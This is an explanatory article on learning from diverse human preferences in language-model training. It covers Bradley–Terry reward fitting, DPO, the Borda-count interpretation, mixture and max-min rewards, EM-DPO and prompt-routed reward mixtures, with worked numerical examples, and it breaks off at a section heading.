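# Learning Many Human Preferences Instead of One Reward: Mixtures, Personal Rewards and Value Dimensions

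## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what changes when people disagree

Preference learning is the stage of AI training in which developers use human judgments of a language model's responses to change how it responds. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to fit a reward model, a function that gives a numerical score to any response to any prompt. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

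The standard procedure learns one score for everybody. But people want different things from the same prompt. One reader likes a short answer and another a thorough one, and people differ more on moral or political questions. Researchers disagree about whether developers should replace the single score, and with what.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and much-copied version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, one for each pair. Developers could instead ask people to write ideal answers, but comparing two responses is often much easier than writing a good one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement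 Learning from Human Feedback*).

A comparison names a winner and gives no score. To get from winners to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers y to a rival y′ then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

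P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If one response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that the first response wins 73 percent of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95 percent, and a difference of 0 gives 50 percent. Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes none of these predictions, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

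Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). This loss is about 0.05 when the winner's reward is 3 higher than the loser's, and about 3.05 when it is 3 lower, in which case training adjusts the model to correct the mistake.

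Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well such a score predicts the choices of new people. They split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of annotators they had trained on and 69.6 percent of the choices of annotators they had not. Two annotators agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so the shared reward predicted a person's choice about as well as another annotator's choice did. However, the annotators were paid contractors from the same few vendors, and they mostly judged everyday requests.

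### From a reward to a policy

A policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average reward of the responses) − β × (divergence of π from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Without this penalty, training can push the policy toward responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

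This problem has an exact solution. With π_ref for the starting model, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 1. At β = 1 the trained policy favors the better one by about 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.2 the ratio is about 148 to 1. A modest lead in the learned score can therefore turn into near-certainty in what the model writes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn about this: an error in combining people's judgments may look minor in the reward and still grow large in the policy.

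InstructGPT's developers approached the best policy by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the probabilities, over and over. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the separate reward model and this loop. Their method, DPO, runs the formula for the best policy backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

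r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) takes a lot of computation because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. The resulting formula for the probability of each recorded choice contains the policy and the starting model but no separate reward, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

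DPO has no separate reward model, but it still assumes that each response has one score and that a logistic curve links scores to choices, as Liu and colleagues note. The problems with fitting one score to many people therefore affect both methods. Developers have since added other training signals, such as judgments by AI models and rewards that a program can check, but no program can check whether an answer is tactful or too long.

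### When the reward depends on the person

Now give each person i a reward function of their own, r_i(x, y). Rewards are heterogeneous when these functions differ between people by more than a constant. Each person still chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, using their own rewards. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the choice of a randomly drawn person as the average of the individual probabilities:

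P(y beats y′) = average over i of σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y′))

The averaging happens after the logistic curve is applied. A single reward model requires the average to be a logistic curve too, and in general it isn't.

For example, suppose half of a population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half picks at random. B then beats A 69 percent of the time (the average of 88 percent in the first half and 50 percent in the second), and C beats B equally often. A single Bradley–Terry reward that matches both figures must predict that C beats A 83 percent of the time, but the true figure is 74 percent. However much the first half prefers C, it can't beat A more than 75 percent of the time, because the other half still picks at random. The single-reward model has no such limit, and its prediction approaches 100 percent as the reward gap grows.

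The size of the misfit depends on how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single reward can't always represent a mixture, using two types of people with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. For this example, the same calculation predicts 91.9 percent when the true figure is 91.7, a difference too small to notice in practice. The misfit is much larger when three equal groups with strong preferences rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. With only two responses, some reward difference always matches the observed split. The misfit appears when the same scores have to fit several comparisons at once, as they do in a reward model.

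*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that fitting one reward to people with different preferences produces the logistic model closest, in KL divergence, to their averaged choice frequencies. If data is unlimited and each response's score can be set independently, that reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

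Differences between annotators do less damage when they affect only reliability. In some models, all annotators share one reward, and therefore one underlying ranking, but careful annotators follow it more closely than hasty ones. The averaged curve is still not logistic, but annotators still choose the better response most of the time. Heterogeneous rewards are harder because people disagree about which response is better.

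### Three sources of disagreement

Annotators can disagree without having different rewards. Suppose people split 50–50 between two responses. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, and all would choose the same way tomorrow. Or everyone may waver, and could answer differently on another day. Or everyone may find the two equally good, or be unable to compare them, and pick one at random because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes these cases as stable differences between people, inconsistency within a person, and ties hidden by a forced choice. It proves that the three can't be told apart from anonymous comparisons, which don't record who made each choice. Yet stable differences call for personalization, wavering for averaging out the noise, and hidden ties for asking a better question or holding back.

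People often contradict their own earlier preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of them. Where they had at first called one response only slightly better, the figure was 58.6 percent, not far above chance. The sample is tiny, but the result is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats choices as probabilistic. Someone with an 80 percent chance of preferring one particular response in every pair would repeat the same choice 68 percent of the time.

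Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem when a person had no preference to begin with, or when the answer depends on how the question is worded. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses from many language models. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. These figures probably overstate the problem for comparisons, because a person's scores can drift without changing which of two responses they would pick. But inconsistency doesn't always cancel out. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed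 the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering yields a better reward model.

A stable disagreement between annotators can come partly from how they read the instructions. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will answer consistently for years, and a retest will show a firm disagreement. A personal reward would learn each annotator's interpretation of the word.

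Hidden ties become visible when raters are allowed to record them. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between responses from two models, ties are more common when the models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1 percent among nearly level pairs. A forced choice would have turned those votes into wins and losses that look like differences of taste. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reviews extensions of the Bradley–Terry model by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970), which treat a tie as a third outcome and so help only if ties have been recorded.

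### Four positions and three aims

Where stable differences remain, researchers have taken four positions on what to learn:

- Keep one shared reward for everyone, and let it strike the balance between people.
- Learn a mixture, in which each person belongs to one of a few types, and each type has its own reward and its share of the population.
- Learn a reward for each person by combining a small set of shared reward functions, the reward basis, with user weights that say how much each part counts for that person.
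- Score named value dimensions such as helpfulness or brevity separately, and decide afterwards how to weigh them.

Even with rewards that capture how people differ, a single policy often has to serve everyone, because the developer can't tell which type a user belongs to, or because a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The developer then needs an aim for the whole population. One option is to maximize average welfare, the mean of everyone's rewards. Another is to protect the worst-off group by choosing the policy whose least satisfied group does as well as possible. A third is to represent groups in proportion to their size, so that a group with a tenth of the population shapes about a tenth of what the model produces.

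An example from Shirali and colleagues shows that the preferred response can depend on how people's preferences are combined. Ninety percent of people slightly prefer response B to response A, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The other ten percent also give A a reward of 0.5 but find B offensive and give it −10. B wins 56 percent of comparisons, so a single reward fitted to them ranks B higher. Average welfare favors A, at 0.5 against −0.1. If the minority gave B −2 instead of −10, average welfare would favor B, at 0.7 against 0.5, but protecting the worst-off group would still favor A. In both cases, proportional representation would have the model give B 90 percent of the time and A 10 percent.

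## The case for one shared reward

The simplest response to disagreement is to keep a single reward model and fit it well. Much of the case for this is practical. Every comparison helps to fit the same function, so one annotator's judgment improves the answers that all users get. New users benefit immediately, without filling in a questionnaire or comparing answers. The developer has only one reward model and one policy to test, and can correct a flaw for all users at once.

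Pooling also makes statistical sense when a question has a right answer. Suppose each annotator independently spots the more accurate of two responses 70 percent of the time. A majority vote among three annotators is then right 78 percent of the time, and a vote among eleven is right 92 percent of the time. Fitting a separate reward to each annotator would preserve each one's mistakes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, accept this reasoning for noisy estimates of a common truth, but argue that it doesn't apply to disagreements caused by different values.

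Some standards of truth and safety shouldn't vary by user, as Shirali and colleagues accept despite their criticism of single rewards. Whether a vaccine works doesn't depend on who is asking, and wanting instructions for making a poison doesn't entitle a user to them. Halpern and colleagues add that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

A shared reward can also favor different answers for different users, because it scores a response to a particular prompt, and the prompt can include the whole conversation so far. For example, it can learn that people who ask for short answers prefer them. But it can't adjust for differences that don't appear in the prompt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these hidden context: anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward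 model. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant. A shared reward can take family income into account if a student mentions it, but many students won't think to.

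### What a single reward computes

Fitting one reward to people who disagree also decides how much each preference counts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective amounts to a collective decision rule. For the Bradley–Terry model, that rule is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century.

Take a single prompt. Let D be the distribution from which developers draw the responses they ask people to compare, and let p(y, z) be the chance that a random person prefers response y to response z. The Borda score of y is its average chance of winning:

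Borda(y) = average of p(y, z) over rivals z drawn from D

By the Borda theorem, if data is unlimited and the fit can give each response any reward, the fitted reward satisfies r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

The proof takes a few lines. The fit minimizes the average of −p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs drawn from D. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For the reward of y, this condition works out to

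average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of p(y, z) over z = Borda(y)

So the fitted model can be wrong about individual pairs, but it gets every response's overall win rate exactly right. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

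According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo's 1929 paper already contains the displayed equation. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the ranking result to RLHF and showed that it still holds under the usual penalty on large rewards. It also holds for DPO, where the ranking is given by how much training has raised or lowered each response's probability.

### The defence of broadly acceptable answers

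A response can earn a high Borda score without being anyone's favorite if it does reasonably well against many rivals. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, which sounds like a sensible default for a product that serves strangers. The standard complaint is that Borda scoring favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

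The economist Eric Maskin defends Borda's rule more formally in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025). Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from reflecting how strongly people feel. His weaker condition also lets the rule count how many other options each person places between the two. Someone who puts five options between x and y probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other. Maskin proves that only Borda's rule satisfies both this condition and several others that nearly all voting rules meet. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend the result to finite groups in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*.

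This defence uses the other options to measure how strongly people feel. In an election, the list of candidates is fixed before anyone votes, but in AI training a language model writes the options, so the measure changes with what it writes.

### When the compromise is nobody's favorite

Shirali and colleagues built an example in which the compromise is a poor choice. Three equally common types of people read summaries. One type gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4. Another gives them 4, 1 and 0. The last type mildly prefers medium, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Average welfare is 4/3 for short summaries, 4/3 for long ones and only 1 for medium ones. The Bradley–Terry model gives these chances of winning:

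| Comparison | Type that likes long | Type that likes short | Type that likes medium | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium beats short | 73.1% | 4.7% | 73.1% | 50.3% |
| Medium beats long | 4.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 50.3% |
| Short beats long | 1.8% | 98.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Medium wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with the other two lengths, while short and long each win 49.8 percent. Medium therefore has the highest Borda score and the highest fitted reward, although it has the lowest average welfare.

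This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the reward difference grows. A difference of 1 raises the chance of winning to 23 percentage points above even, and a difference of 3 raises it to only 45 points above. A preference three times as strong therefore counts for less than twice as much, so two mild preferences for the medium option outweigh one strong preference against it.

The fitted reward scores medium summaries just 0.013 above the other two lengths. At β = 0.2, and with a starting model that is equally likely to write each of the three lengths, the trained policy writes medium summaries about 35 percent of the time, and average welfare is 1.22. A policy trained on the true average rewards would write them 9 percent of the time, with an average welfare of 1.30. This loss is modest, but it grows if the developer optimizes harder, because with a small enough β even a lead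 of 0.013 makes the policy write medium summaries almost every time.

Such a thin lead is also easy to manipulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In this example, people who like long summaries already choose them over medium ones 95 percent of the time and over short ones 98 percent of the time. If they always chose long summaries, the win rate for long summaries would rise to 50.9 percent, enough for first place.

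### When a third response decides the winner

Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types and three responses. The first type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 is best for average welfare. It also wins 50.2 percent of comparisons with response 1 and 52.0 percent of comparisons with response 3.

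But response 1 does better against response 3, winning 57.5 percent of the time, so its Borda score improves as response 3 turns up more often in the comparisons. If the developer samples responses 1 and 2 equally often, response 2 has the highest fitted reward until response 3 makes up about 3.7 percent of the sample. Above that, response 1 has the highest. The top response changes even though nobody's preferences do, and more data won't prevent this because the theorem already assumes an unlimited amount.

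The winner also depends on how consistently people choose the response they prefer. When the developer samples all three responses equally often, response 1 ranks first. If everyone kept the same rewards but chose less consistently, as though each reward difference were half as large, response 2 would rank first.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning from each group's answers, then calculated Borda scores under different ways of sampling the answer options. In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the third of four options had the highest Borda score, although it was no group's first choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average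 reward. A moderate change in sampling moved a different option to the top of the Borda ranking. Across 1,519 questions, some change in sampling altered the Borda ranking in 306, or about one in five, and the top option in 136. These results show that real opinions can produce such sensitivity, but they don't measure how often it affects language models, because nobody in the surveys compared chatbot responses.

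### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in different words, which makes the sampling problem hard to avoid. If a dataset has 49 paraphrases of response 1, 49 of response 2 and two of response 3, response 2 ranks first. Adding two more paraphrases of response 3 raises its share from 2 to 3.9 percent, which is enough to put response 1 first.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness in general. Adding a response almost identical to an existing one can noticeably change the rewards of the others. They fix this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two responses' weights. In their example, three responses lie at corners of a square and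 have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the last response, the copy and the original have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If people's rewards change smoothly across the space, the copy's effect on the fitted rewards shrinks toward zero as it gets closer to the original.

The researchers tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris," using a language model to simulate three types of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward until near-duplicates were added to the data, and then descriptions about art did. With the weighted fit, adding near-duplicates barely changed the rewards. The researchers designed this case to show the problem and don't claim to know how common near-duplicates are in practice.

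The remedy also requires a measure of distance between responses. Two answers can share nearly all their words but differ in the one that matters, as when one has "safe" where the other has "unsafe," so someone has to choose a representation that separates them.

### Ranking a pair against everyone's wishes

The Borda theorem assumes that fitting can give each response any reward, independently of the others. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the text, and changing one reward changes others. Ge and colleagues prove that, with this constraint, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even though everyone prefers the other.

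They study linear rewards, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results. In a version of their construction with numbers filled in, responses a, b and c have two features each, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of people rank them a, b, c, and one third rank them c, b, a. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of 0.

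Now add a close variant of each response. The variant of c has slightly less of the first feature, by an amount ε, and slightly more of the second, by ε/2. The majority weigh the features at 1 and 3, so they gain −ε + 1.5ε = 0.5ε from the change. The minority weigh them at −1 and 0, so they gain ε. Everybody prefers the variant. But if ε is small, the new comparisons hardly change the fitted weights, and the learned reward of the variant is about 0.47ε lower than that of c. (The original proof contains a wrong value for the majority's weights, as Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note. Replacing it, as here, saves the result.)

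Even a tiny mistake about two nearly identical responses matters, because a linear reward repeats it over any distance. Any response that differs from c in the same direction, however far, is better for everyone but scores lower, so training a policy on this reward pushes the policy away from those improvements.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to disagreements that limit how large the weights can grow. When people disagree about a comparison, a large reward difference in either direction increases the loss, because it assigns a very low probability to one side's choices. With the weights limited, the fit prioritizes the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are the frequent ones and those between very different responses. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has little effect on the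 loss, so the fit can violate it.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same failure can occur with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, and the proofs don't establish how often large reward models fail this way. Unanimity is also rare among many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then score higher than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

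There are several ways to prevent it. Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that counts how many rivals each response beats by majority. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the most wins among those that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The ranking follows the majority on every pair when a linear reward can do so. But the rule requires the majority's choice on every pair, and in ordinary training data most pairs are never compared. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fit and change the data. If the differences between compared responses cover all directions in the feature space evenly and are all the same size, a linear reward respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, although it can still contradict majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues penalize the linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference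 it gets wrong. On a dataset of real human judgments, their reward made 16 percent fewer such errors than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

### What a better rule can repair

None of these repairs requires a model of individuals, and neither does fixing the problems with sampling and near-duplicates. Reweighting makes the outcome stable but not necessarily right. If the three responses in the sampling example get equal weights, response 1 still wins. A rule that picks whichever response beats every rival head to head chooses response 2, however often response 3 appears. Developers already come close to such a rule when they ask several annotators about each pair and train on the majority's choice, because the fit then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win head-to-head comparisons, also picks response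 2, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that its worst-case loss of average welfare is smaller than RLHF's. However, such rules need a lot of data when opinion is close. Telling a win rate of 50.2 percent from an even split with reasonable confidence would take more than 200,000 votes on responses 1 and 2.

In the summary example, however, medium beats both short and long head to head, so majority rules and Nash learning choose it too. No rule that uses only the population's win rates can do better. If everyone had the same reward and liked medium 0.013 more than short or long, the win rates would be 50.3, 50.3 and 50.0 percent, the same as in the table. Medium would be the best choice for that population, but it is the worst for the original one, and a rule that uses only win rates has to give both the same answer.

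Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy that keeps one model for everyone. Their method estimates a spread of possible scores for each response, and a wide spread suggests that something hidden may be affecting people's choices. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without labels showing who had judged what. When they lowered the scores of responses with a wide spread, the reward model was much less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But a wide spread doesn't show whether people who like long summaries care more than those who like medium ones. To learn that, the developer needs to know how strongly people feel, or at least which choices came from the same person.

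A developer who knew this could raise average welfare from 1 to 4/3 with a single policy, by having it write short or long summaries instead of medium ones. Giving each type of reader their favorite length would raise it to 3. A shared reward can capture some of that gain when users say what length they want. When they don't, the developer has to work out what type of reader is asking.

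## The case for a few types of people, each with its own reward

Many people share tastes. If readers who like short summaries also like short emails and short explanations, a developer can learn one reward for all of them and another for readers who like detail. Supporters of this approach think disagreement falls into clusters and that a handful of reward models can capture most of it. In the summary example, three rewards would give every reader their favorite length.

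A few rewards are also easier to learn and test than one for each person. Annotators of the same type pool their data, so someone who has made only ten comparisons still gets a reward based on thousands. A developer can test five policies thoroughly before release, but couldn't do the same for five million.

In a mixture, the chance that a random person prefers one response to another is the average of the types' Bradley–Terry probabilities, weighted by each type's share of the population. The developer doesn't know which type each annotator belongs to, so the types and their rewards have to be learned together. If the developer knew the types, they could fit each reward in the usual way, and if they knew the rewards, they could match each annotator to the one that best fits their choices. Most methods alternate between these two steps.

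### Protecting the worst-off type

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin their case for several rewards with what they call an impossibility theorem. They compare how well a type does under a policy trained only for that type and under a policy trained on a single shared reward. They prove that the gap is at least

c × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the type's share of the population, ε measures how far its choices stand apart from those of the other types, and c depends on the model and on β. Rare and unusual types therefore lose the most. The effect of rarity is mild, however: when a type shrinks from half of the population to a tenth, the bound doesn't quite double.

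The word "impossibility" overstates this result. When two types have different ideal policies, no training method can produce a single policy that is ideal for both. Chakraborty and colleagues also propose a single policy for everyone, so theirs has the same limitation and changes only who bears the loss.

The method first sorts annotators into types by assigning each one to the reward model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability, retraining each reward model on its assigned annotators, and repeating. It then looks for the policy that maximizes the average reward of the type that gets the least, with the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. In practice, training repeatedly finds the type with the lowest current reward and adjusts the policy to raise it.

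Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, a small early language model, which they trained to write film reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews, and 20 percent preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test, because one review can satisfy both types of annotator.

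A larger experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences. The sorting step placed every user in the right type by the fourth round. With equal numbers of two types, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one type's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When the first type outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figures were 72 and 42 percent, so the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance. By the minority's standards, a policy trained on that reward beat the original model 45 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the max-min policy.

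However, the max-min policy had the advantage of training data with equal numbers of both types. A single reward trained on equal numbers scored 52 percent by the same standards, which cuts the improvement from 15 points to 8. For the other two pairs of types in the experiment, the equivalent improvements were 2 and 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

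Balanced data matters because a type with few annotators gets a poorly fitted reward, and maximizing that reward doesn't help those people much. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The max-min policy served both types about equally well only once the minority reached about 20 percent of the population.

### Guessing types and retraining

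Sorting each annotator into exactly one type can be premature when they have made only a few choices. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use probabilities instead. Their method, EM-DPO, combines DPO with expectation–maximization, a standard way to fit a statistical model when some of the data is missing. Here the missing data is each annotator's type. The method works as follows:

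1. Make K copies of the language model, one for each type, and give each type a share of the population.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability that they belong to each type, given the choices they made.
3. Retrain each type's model with DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that type.
4. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities, and go back to step 2.

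Step 2 applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's share by the probability that the type's model gives to each of the annotator's choices, then divides the result by the total for all types.

For example, suppose that there are two types, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and that an annotator has made three comparisons. The current models give these probabilities to the responses that she chose:

| | Share | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Product |
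|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.134 |
| Type 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.043 |

The probability that she belongs to type 1 is 0.134 / (0.134 + 0.043), or about 0.76. In the next round of training, each of her comparisons has a weight of 0.76 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. If there were only two other annotators, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20 of belonging to type 1, the new share of type 1 would be (0.76 + 0.90 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.62.

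Three comparisons leave real doubt about her type, but more comparisons quickly reduce it. If she made 30 comparisons with the same pattern of probabilities, the calculated probability that she is type 1 would be above 99.9 percent.

The K copies have to start out different. If they were identical, they would all assign the same probability to any given choice, every annotator would get the same weights, and the copies would stay identical. So Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough grouping of the annotators by a simpler clustering method. They acknowledge that a bad start can leave the procedure stuck with a poor set of types.

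### Combining the models by regret

EM-DPO produces one policy for each type, which is enough if the developer knows each user's type. If not, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into a single one, chosen to minimize the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared one.

Minimizing the largest regret can lead to a different choice from maximizing the lowest reward. Suppose a hard-to-please type gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0.5, and an enthusiastic type gives them 4 and 10. The lowest reward is 1 with A and 0.5 with B, so a max-min rule picks A. The enthusiastic type then gets 6 less than it would with B, while the hard-to-please type gets 0.5 more. The largest regret is therefore 6 with A and 0.5 with B, so a regret rule picks B. Regret also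 doesn't depend on the absolute level of each type's rewards, which comparisons can't reveal.

To find such a policy, the researchers begin with equal weights on all types and train one model with DPO. They then measure each type's regret, give more weight to the types with the most regret, and continue training. They don't need a separate reward model for this, because DPO lets them calculate each type's rewards from its policy.

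They tested the whole procedure on simulated users who each answered 32 opinion questions in the proportions that polls had found in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret was 1.73 for the combined policy and 3.18 for ordinary DPO. But separate models for each type hardly improved predictions, since they can't add much accuracy when most questions have the same popular answer everywhere. Averaged over the four countries, the best EM-DPO model for each country predicted 73.5 percent of choices, compared with 73.0 percent for a single DPO model. Models trained with each user's country known reached only 74.0 percent.

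A second test used simulated personalities, including two that were exact opposites, and each user made a single comparison. Models trained with the types known predicted 71 to 77 percent of choices. EM-DPO predicted only 52 to 65 percent, because one comparison reveals almost nothing about a person's other choices. Asking each user to pick the best of three responses raised accuracy for the two opposite types to 58 percent. The third option helps because it increases what a comparison can reveal in principle.

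### Letting the prompt choose the reward

A person can want precision from a medical answer and playfulness from a birthday poem. Fixed types handle this poorly because they assign each person one reward for every prompt. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead use a small network, called a router, to set the weight of each reward in the mixture according to the prompt.

Training has two stages. In the first, the rewards and the router learn together from ordinary comparisons, with a penalty that keeps one reward from taking over. In the second, the researchers add a description of what the user wants. For a request to design a house layout in HTML, for instance, the description asks for clear and easy-to-follow instructions. They use 50 examples for each quality to teach the router which rewards suit which descriptions. For every example, they update the weights by the rule

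new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−loss / τ)

where the loss is −log of the probability that a reward gives to the recorded choice. With τ = 1, this is the same calculation as in the table above. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, so nearly all the weight goes to whichever reward fits best. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the description.

On a test set with nine qualities, such as clarity, humor and factual accuracy, MiCRo predicted 82 percent of preferences, compared with 66 percent for a single reward. Much of that gap comes from the training data, which contained contradictory judgments of the same responses, each based on a different quality. After training on a large general-purpose dataset, the single reward reached 80.0 percent and MiCRo 81.1. Unlike the single reward, MiCRo also had the descriptions.

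The learned rewards support the idea that a few are enough. Shen and colleagues trained ten for this test set, and nine of them fall into two groups. Six do well on creativity and storytelling and badly on clarity and scientific rigor, while three do the reverse. The tenth does reasonably well on most qualities. These groups show which qualities go together, but they can't show that any person consistently fits one group, because the method doesn't record who made each comparison.

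### Matching the split without knowing who voted

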